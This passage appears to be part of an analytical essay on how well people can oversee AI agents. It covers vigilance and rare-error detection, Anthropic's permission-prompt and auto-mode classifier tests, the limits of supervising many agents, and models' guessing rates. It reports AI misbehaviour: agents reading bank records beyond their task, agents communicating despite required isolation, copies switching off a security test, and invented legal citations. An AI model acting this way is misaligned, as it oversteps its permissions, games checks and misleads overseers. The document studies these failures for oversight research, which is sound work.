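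Thomson and colleagues objected that much of this loss could be an illusion, because people in these experiments make almost no false alarms. Suppose an engineer becomes more reluctant to report errors, and her true false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,000. In a session with 200 sound items, she will probably make no false alarms before or after the change. The researcher sees only her hit rate fall, from 84% to 69%, and calculates that d′ has dropped by half a point, although her sensitivity is the same.

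A third explanation is that people sometimes stop looking. An engineer who scrolls through a file while thinking about something else reports neither real faults nor false ones, and in the data this looks like a mixture of reluctance to report and lost sensitivity. One recent analysis that allowed for such lapses found more reluctance, lower sensitivity and more lapses together. When other researchers applied the method to a large set of earlier results, they found evidence of lapses but no longer of a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured fall in sensitivity can be an artefact, but that rejecting it in every situation goes too far. They doubt that any single theory will explain the decrement.

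People may grow more reluctant to report targets during a watch because they tend to start out expecting more targets than there are, then adjust their reports to what they find. An analysis of 30 published studies found strong support for this explanation. If it is right, part of what looks like fatigue is people learning that targets are rare.

### Missing what seldom appears

Rarity causes people to miss targets even when they aren't tired or in a hurry, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%. A double step on Mackworth's clock can pass while someone's attention wanders, but in searches like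 these the display stays on the screen until the person responds.

Wolfe and Van Wert's explanation is that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target. Another suggestion is that they get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people could often correct such misses when given the chance. But Kunar points to several later experiments in which people still missed rare targets more often after the researchers had removed these slips.

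The evidence for a change in criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Small studies tended to show larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true average could be lower. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

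Reluctance to report a fault is often sensible. If 1% of items are faulty, an evaluator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a fault only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. With a d′ of 2, she would then catch only about 10% of the faults. This policy is right if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but it is terrible when a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a miss exposes patient records.

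Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect occurs among experts doing their real jobs. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

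In the clinic the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and in the later session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be chance. By the formulas above, c was 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the session, so the radiologists were more reluctant to flag a case when cancer was rare. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic (1.4 versus 1.8), but with only 50 cancers this could be chance too.

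The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the clinic, the radiologists had their usual workload and believed that a patient's health depended on their answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this belief should have made them more careful there, which would make the difference in performance harder to explain without rarity. They couldn't have changed only the cancer rate in the clinic, since radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

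### When AI makes fewer mistakes

The low-prevalence effect means that as an AI system becomes more reliable, its remaining errors become harder to catch. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 items and misses faults at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found.

| Share of items that are faulty | Faults | Share missed | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
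| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Fewer faults get through when the AI is better, but a fifty-fold improvement in the AI reduces them only about twelve-fold, because the evaluator has become worse at catching them.

The effect may be much stronger for faults rarer than this. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If evaluators behaved like these players, they would miss an average of 0.8 faults per 1,000 items from an AI system that made ten, and 0.73 from a system that made one, so a tenfold improvement in the AI would make almost no difference to how many faults reached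 users. This is a rough calculation from a game, and the rarest items may also have been harder to see, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

The game also suggests that people respond to how common each kind of target is, rather than how common targets are overall. Mitroff makes the same point about mammograms, where a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, an engineer might find a bug in one of every ten changes but see a deleted permission check only once in several years.

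### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The best evidence on how this affects the supervision of AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans instead. In this mode, an AI classifier decides whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision.

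A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester approved and missed six that the tester blocked. Having both check each command would therefore have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught alone.

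People also blocked dangerous commands less often later in a session, stopping about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This may be a vigilance decrement, but it could equally be the low-prevalence effect, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has also learned to expect harmless ones. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

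Anthropic does not report how often the testers blocked safe commands, so nobody can calculate d′ or c for them. As a rough guide, ordinary users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at the same rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, so they would have been poor at telling safe commands from unsafe ones and very reluctant to object. Their 5% rate late in a session would be hardly better than rejecting prompts at random.

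Users' behaviour outside the experiment is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, but a perfect evaluator would also approve nearly all the prompts, because most commands are harmless. People also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, which has little to do with spotting danger. Still, the 39% rejection rate does show that the same users are willing to say no when they have a view on the question.

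The experiment has two weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want the classifier to do better, though the gap is too wide for a small bias to explain. The gap also depends on the choice of commands, and a classifier designed to block destructive actions should do well on clearly destructive commands. Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about AI tools, finds it entirely plausible that auto mode beats constant approval, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

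The other weakness is that the testers had nothing at stake. The code wasn't theirs, and they were paid whether or not it survived. Kunar and colleagues found that students who searched mammograms for rare cancers missed fewer when the researchers first stressed the medical importance of the task. So developers protecting their own company's database would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

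But they may not catch nearly enough. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference. Also, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts entirely, which makes s zero for every command.

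Fatigue and rarity can't fully explain bad approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Overreach was common and the day was short, yet Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that people explicitly approved most of the overreach that took place. They may have thought the extra actions were helpful, which is a matter of judgement rather than attention.

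Some prompts also give too little information for attention to help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of them users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and even an attentive engineer can't see that code in the prompt.

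Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, warn tool designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from a tired user's clicks to allow all deletions would keep allowing them after she had rested.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

Many obvious remedies for missing rare targets do not work. Making people wait before they answer doesn't remove the problem, and neither does splitting each display in two or showing people which parts they haven't looked at yet. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right.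 This also increased false alarms.

Planting known errors throughout the work is a variation on this idea. Airports already do this with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and circled the T on the screen after each one. The other students got a burst of 50 displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Both methods improved detection of the real targets by similar amounts.

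The gains were useful but modest. In the fourth experiment, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. The planted targets helped even when the students received no feedback on them, which suggests they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback still improved accuracy overall.

Planted targets helped only with targets that resembled them. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, and every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in another experiment showed why. Students looked first at the items that resembled the more frequently planted letter, but they did not inspect more of each display. An engineer whose team plants missing permission checks may therefore get better at finding them but stay just as likely to overlook a wrong dosage unit. This is a serious limitation with AI systems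 because the most worrying errors may be of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. But in every condition, false alarms occurred on fewer than 3% of the displays without a target, so a small increase would have been hard to detect, and the researchers could not calculate d′ or c. Participants were also searching for a T among Ls, which is easy to recognize once you look at it, whereas judging whether code is dangerous leaves far more room for false alarms.

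When people become more willing to report faults without getting better at distinguishing them from non-faults, they raise more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some students that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These students then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell when cancer was present (d′) did not change reliably. Telling students that both their misses and their false alarms were high increased false alarms without reducing misses.

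Suppose the reluctant engineer from the earlier example reviews 1,000 code changes, 10 of which are faulty. If she lowers her criterion from 0.5 to 0, she catches 84% of the faults instead of 69%, or about one and a half more. Her false-alarm rate rises from 7% to 16%, which adds about 90 false alarms, or about 60 for each extra fault she catches. That trade is worthwhile for commands that could delete a hospital's database, but not for spelling mistakes on a settings page.

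Planted errors also take time. In the first experiment, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To raise the share of faulty items in 1,000 code changes from 1% to 10%, a team would have to plant 100 faults, ten times the number of real ones. It would also have to make sure it removed every planted fault before release.

Even a few planted errors help measure an evaluator's detection rate. Without them, she seldom learns what she has missed, so she may stay confident. If she catches 35 of 50 planted faults, her detection rate is about 70%, so if she has also found seven real faults, she has probably missed about three. The less the planted faults resemble real ones, the less reliable this estimate is. Another reason for modest expectations is that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having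 two people screen each image.

Feedback on real work can do harm if it comes after every item. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they were told after each trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that no target had been present. A review tool that told an engineer she was right each time she approved a harmless change might therefore lead her to expect no faults.

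### Whether models lose alertness

A language model doesn't tire as a person does. Its parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so given exactly the same text, it runs the same computation the millionth time as the first. This fits Anthropic's experiment, in which the classifier's block rate stayed level as sessions went on, while the testers' rate fell by more than two thirds.

A long session can still make a model less accurate, because experiments reviewed by Kutomanov showed that accuracy can fall as the input grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier that checks the agent's actions sees only those actions and the user's messages. When the developers also gave it the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, it did worse at catching actions that went too far. They suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less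 room to influence the classifier's decision.

Some of the classifier's mistakes resemble a person's habit of approving. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Each approval in a session gives the classifier another chance to make this mistake.

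Developers can deal with much of this by giving the model a fresh context for each decision. The steady block rate is good evidence that a model can judge short, separate commands without getting worse over time. It is weaker evidence about a model that has to follow one agent's work for a whole day, where a fresh context would leave out what the agent did that morning.

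## Supervising many agents at once

An engineer who runs three coding agents can't follow them all at once. She reads what one has changed, answers a question from another, then goes back to the first and tries to remember where she was. Psychologists have measured how much this switching hurts performance, and robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can supervise.

### Why people take turns between tasks

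In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses a key to show whether it was high or low. A fraction of a second later she sees a letter and presses another key to identify it. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer she takes to respond to it, while her response to the tone hardly changes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* describes the usual explanation, which is that people can perceive the letter while they deal with the tone but can choose only one response at a time.

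Suppose it takes 100 milliseconds to perceive each signal, 200 to choose a response and 100 to press the key. A person then takes 400 milliseconds to respond to a letter on its own. If the tone and the letter arrive together, she can't start choosing her response to the letter until 300 milliseconds have passed. This adds a 200-millisecond wait, so she takes 600 milliseconds to respond to the letter. If the letter arrives 150 milliseconds after the tone, the wait shrinks to 50 milliseconds.

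*Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes a dispute among psychologists over whether the brain imposes this limit or people choose to work in sequence. If it is a choice, people might learn to overlap simple tasks more. But judging code takes minutes and fills working memory, so an engineer would probably have to check one agent's code at a time either way.

Switching between tasks itself slows people down. *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization* reports that people who alternated between two ways of sorting images took an average of 168 milliseconds longer after a switch. In *On the relevance of the alpha frequency oscillation's small-world network architecture*, the delay was 47 milliseconds when a cue told people which task came next and 99 milliseconds when they had to remember it. They answered correctly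 on 94.1% of repeats and 91.6% of switches. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* notes that part of the delay often remains even when people have plenty of time to prepare.

A hundred switches a day, at 168 milliseconds each, would take an engineer 17 seconds. She loses more time working out where she was. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing* tested people on a memorised eight-step procedure that took them about 2.7 seconds a step. They needed 2.1 seconds to resume after a short interruption and 4.2 seconds after a long one. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found shorter delays of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, which depended on where in the task the interruption came but not on how long it lasted. People also make more errors in interrupted tasks and often forget to go back to them, according to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption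 costs in task-interruption contexts*.

These tasks have only a few steps to remember, but an engineer returning to an agent has to recall what she asked it to do, what it has tried and which parts she has already checked, and this could easily take minutes.

### The fan-out formula

In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other researchers in human-robot interaction developed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working. Applied to AI agents, it is

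agents per supervisor = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to check it and set it going again. She can attend to other agents while one runs, so the number she can supervise is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus 1 for the agent that is running.

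Suppose a coding agent can work for 30 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of checking. The formula gives 30 / 5 + 1 = 7 agents. Checking all seven in turn takes 35 minutes, so the engineer gets back to the first just as it finishes its next 30 minutes of work.

This schedule leaves her no time to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes three minutes, each interaction takes eight minutes and the result is 30 / 8 + 1 = 4.75, so she can supervise only four agents.

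The formula also assumes that agents need attention at regular intervals. In practice, three might finish at once and then none for twenty minutes. Operations researchers have a standard model for a similar problem, in which one mechanic looks after several machines that break down at random. The table uses this model to estimate how long an agent waits for the engineer, on average, each time it needs a check. It assumes that running and interaction times are random, with exponential distributions and the averages above.

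| Agents | Wait if she recalls the context at once | Wait if recalling it takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 5 | 4.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| 7 | 8.0 minutes | 21.0 minutes |

Even if the engineer could recall context instantly, seven agents would each wait eight minutes per check, although she would be idle almost a fifth of the time. To keep the average wait below five minutes, she could run five agents, or only three if she needs time to recover context.

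She can always raise the number of agents by checking less. With one-minute checks, the formula would allow 31 agents, but it measures only whether she keeps up, not how many errors she catches. It also assumes she is equally alert all day, though *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) found declines within about 12 minutes when people did two tasks at once.

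Letting agents run for longer may not help much either. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. If neglect time rose from 30 to 270 minutes and a check still took five, one person could supervise 55 agents. But each agent would produce more between checks, and if checking also took nine times as long, the number would fall back to seven.

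Neglect time is hard to estimate for coding agents, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working without any visible sign of the mistake. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but more often corrected it after it had finished.

### How many agents people run

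Most people who use agents at work still run one at a time. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 69% of respondents described their current setup as a single agent. People with several agents were more likely to use them every day than people with one. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* gives a median of five agents, but the question was about the respondent's whole team.

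Experienced users run more agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft, recruited because they often ran more than two coding sessions at once. Eight of them usually ran three. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight sessions on their own machines, though one also described handing small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a practitioner reports running three to eight agents in a grid of windows.

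The developers Long and colleagues interviewed often failed to notice that an agent was waiting for an answer. One developer would turn to the details of a second session and then be unable to remember, or even find, the instructions for the first. Several kept written logs for each session, and one read these instead of the code. Reading the logs saves time, but the developer then depends on the agent's account of what it did.

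The team built a tool to help with these problems. It plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session and shows on a dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers had up to 20 minutes for each of two sets of six small coding tasks, one with the tool and one without. The table shows the average results.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
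| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last three rows are the developers' own ratings. The differences in control and redirection were small enough to be due to chance, and with only 16 people the study could have missed a modest improvement. The experiment shows that better displays help people keep more agents busy, but the developers didn't have to review any code, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have checked the extra work.

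People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, according to Anthropic's data in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share also grows with experience. Users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

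That may be a sensible use of attention, since users who no longer have to approve routine commands can spend the time on the ones that matter. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users miss, and experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Users also have to be watching to step in, and an engineer who divides her time equally among seven agents watches each one about a seventh of the time.

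### The load on the person who approves

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising even one agent demands more than people can sustain. The person approving its actions is usually also its user, so she is trying to finish her own job while looking for reasons to stop. For each decision, she has to assess the action as an expert would, foresee unintended effects, and keep track of the agent's goals, plan and past actions. The information she needs is scattered across several places, some of which change or disappear during the run.

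A person supervising several agents also has to remember which plan each request belongs to. Seven agents that each ask for approval every ten minutes make 42 requests an hour. If she needs half a minute to recall the plan behind each one, recall takes 21 minutes of that hour, not counting the time she needs to judge the requests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, beyond the problem of overload, "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who mostly approves gets less practice at the work itself and knows less about its current state, so she is poorly prepared when she has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next model, hurried approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which encourage people to approve even faster.

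One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to approve actions in a plan already under way. Claude Code users have clearly adapted in some ways, but it is unclear whether their new habits catch more errors.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem. They think tools are necessary but that organisations also have to change the job, for example by dividing long-running work into shifts. Long and colleagues' results fit this view, since their tool made agents much easier to track but did not clearly improve control. The evidence that supervising agents makes people less skilled is weaker. Much of it comes from users' own accounts and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so for people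 who supervise agents the claim is still largely a prediction.

### What checks of single agents miss

Even a supervisor with time to check every agent thoroughly could miss what the agents do together. Suppose a medical-records service allows each agent to open up to 20 patient files per task. A hundred agents each open ten files, for reasons that look legitimate, and save copies to the same folder. Every log shows an agent well within its limit, but the folder now holds the records of 1,000 patients.

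Agents can cause such problems without planning to. One may rename a function while another writes code that still uses the old name. Of the 16 participants in Long and colleagues' experiment, 14 had previously seen agents make overlapping or conflicting changes. Developers usually try to prevent this by giving agents separate tasks or separate copies of the code. One interviewee let agents work on overlapping parts and spent longer reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another.

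Isolation between agents can also fail without the supervisor knowing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another when they were meant to be isolated. A reviewer who read one agent's log might see a message, but would need the other logs to learn how many agents took part and what they achieved together.

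Agents can act alike even without exchanging messages. Copies of one model with similar instructions may all choose the same shortcut, such as switching off a slow security test. This looks like a small local decision in one agent's log, but if a hundred agents all do it, none of their work has gone through the test. To notice this, someone has to compare the agents' actions or look at what they share, such as files, databases and test settings.

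### Copies of a model have to combine their findings

Developers can run a separate copy of a monitoring model for each agent, so no agent has to wait its turn and no copy has to switch between plans. With a thousand agents, each copy can look for faults in its own agent's work about as well as if that agent were the only one.

Copying is less useful for faults that involve several agents. The copies watching the hundred agents in the medical-records example would each see ten files opened for a plausible reason, so none would have grounds to object. Detecting the fault requires combining their observations. If a thousand copies each wrote a 200-word report, a person would need 14 hours to read them all. Another model could read them much faster, but a copy that saw nothing wrong might leave the folder's name out of its report. Giving one model the complete logs would avoid this omission,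 but a million-token context window would hold only 19 logs of 52,000 tokens each.

METR had a similar problem in its investigation, where three people had over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. It reports that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Groups of agents can also fail to use evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all the failed runs, no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample leaves out successful runs, in which agents may have acted on such evidence. The study estimates that a separate judge reading the unused evidence could have caught many of these failures, but it did not test one.

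## Knowledge and expertise

Even a supervisor who has plenty of time and gives a single agent her full attention will miss an error she doesn't know enough to recognise. Lack of knowledge lowers u in P(catch), the chance that someone who examines a fault can understand why it is wrong. People acquire knowledge slowly and mostly one field at a time, while a language model learns from text on almost every subject at once.

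### Why human expertise is narrow

Chase and Simon, who ran the chess experiment with real and random positions, estimated that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. Few other fields have such estimates. If each took 10,000 hours, someone who studied 2,000 hours a year could master eight fields in a 40-year career, but would have no working time left to apply what they learned.

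People also forget what they stop using. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published tests of 733 people who had learned Spanish at school or college, some of them 50 years earlier. They lost much of their Spanish in the first three to six years, then kept most of the rest for decades. An engineer who studied cryptography ten years ago probably remembers what a digital signature is for, but may not remember the details that can make one insecure.

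Looking things up is a weak substitute for expertise. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer options. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives scores of about 65% for experts in the subject and 34% for non-experts with web access. Guessing alone would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. On questions this hard, an evaluator with a search engine is therefore much less accurate than a specialist, and even the specialists were often wrong.

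### Breadth and Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of how widely models know academic subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of a psalm are closed, based on recent research into how medieval scholars pronounced Biblical Hebrew. Someone who can check the answer to the first question probably can't check the answer to the second.

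The organisers tried each question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions remained, and experts reviewed these and chose the final set. The models' low scores were therefore partly a result of this selection. OpenAI's o1, the best model on the full set in early 2025, got 8.0%.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Unlike o1, that model had tools, so part of the increase may come from searching and calculating rather than knowing more. The questions have also been public since 2025, although Phan and colleagues kept a private set to test whether models do better on the public ones. Neither is likely to explain most of the rise from 8% to 74%, and no person could come close to that score across a hundred subjects without help.

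Some of the exam's official answers are wrong, which illustrates how few people can judge a specialised claim. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, even though experts had written those answers and other people with graduate degrees had reviewed them. The organisers have since released a corrected set of 1,000 questions.

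Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself show an ability to do research. Models have since shown some research ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. Knowing a lot still doesn't make a model reliable at ordinary jobs. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects.

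### How often models guess

Specialists can usually tell where their knowledge ends, but the models tested on Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.) in early 2025 could not. The paper compared the confidence that models stated for each answer with how often they were right. o1 had a calibration error of 83 points, the same as a model that was 91% confident on every question and right on 8% of them.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures something similar in current models. It asks difficult factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and lets the model decline to answer. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

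guessing rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partly correct one or none. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

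A rate of 59% leaves out the questions the model got right, so it is not the share of the model's answers that are false. An evaluator needs to know that share, and the table gives it for three of the models, ignoring partly correct answers.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |
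| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |

The 65% for Opus follows from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Which model is better depends on who is checking. A specialist who recognises false answers might prefer Opus, which gets 17 more questions right per hundred than Argon. Someone who can't tell true answers from false would be safer with Argon, whose answers are about a fifth as likely to be wrong. These figures are for hard questions, because the firm removed ones that had become too easy. All three models should do better on everyday facts.

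Models don't automatically guess less as they improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, but that its successor guesses more. Carbon knows more than Argon and also guesses more. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed the way developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to decline.

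### What models keep from experience

Using a language model doesn't change its parameters, which is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage in 2025. If an engineer tells an agent on Monday that one clinic's patient numbers can begin with a zero, a new session on Tuesday will start without that fact unless something outside the model has stored it.

Agents increasingly store such facts themselves by writing notes to files that they can read in later sessions. Anthropic tested this with Slay the Spire, a card game that people get better at over many attempts. Access to lasting notes improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved an earlier model's, Opus 4.8. Fable also reached the game's final act three times as often. These results suggest that models are getting better at writing useful notes or at using them, though the ratios don't measure how well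 either model played.

Notes are better for recording facts and rules than skills. An engineer who has reviewed 500 changes from the same team may have a sense of where the team makes mistakes that she couldn't put into words, while an agent has only what it wrote down. Developers can also retrain a model on data from its work, which Bowkis and colleagues call a promising way to maintain its performance when conditions change. But the developer decides when to retrain, and the engineer who corrected the agent may never learn whether her correction made any difference.

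Notes are easier to oversee than human memory because an evaluator can read them. She has good reason to, because an agent that wrongly writes down "exports don't need a permission check" may repeat the mistake in every later session. The engineer often knows things about her clinic that no model has had access to, though Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

### What an evaluator misses without the knowledge

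A false statement looks much like a true one to somebody who doesn't know the subject. For example, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

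An invented citation names two parties, a court and a year, just as a real one does, so only a reader who knows the case law would find it odd. The attorneys could still have looked the cases up in a few minutes, so this was partly a failure to check at all. It would be harder to catch the AI citing a real case for something the court never decided. A reader who looked up the case would see that it exists, but would need legal training to notice that it doesn't support the argument. The tracker counts only the invented citations that somebody noticed.

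Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because a reader has to know already that a fact belongs in the answer to notice that it is missing. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis found that it was more likely to leave out key facts. Testers can detect this because they know which facts a good answer contains. Someone who asks such a question in real life usually does so because she doesn't know the answer. If the answer correctly covers nine of the ten things it should warn her about, checking those nine won't alert her to the tenth.

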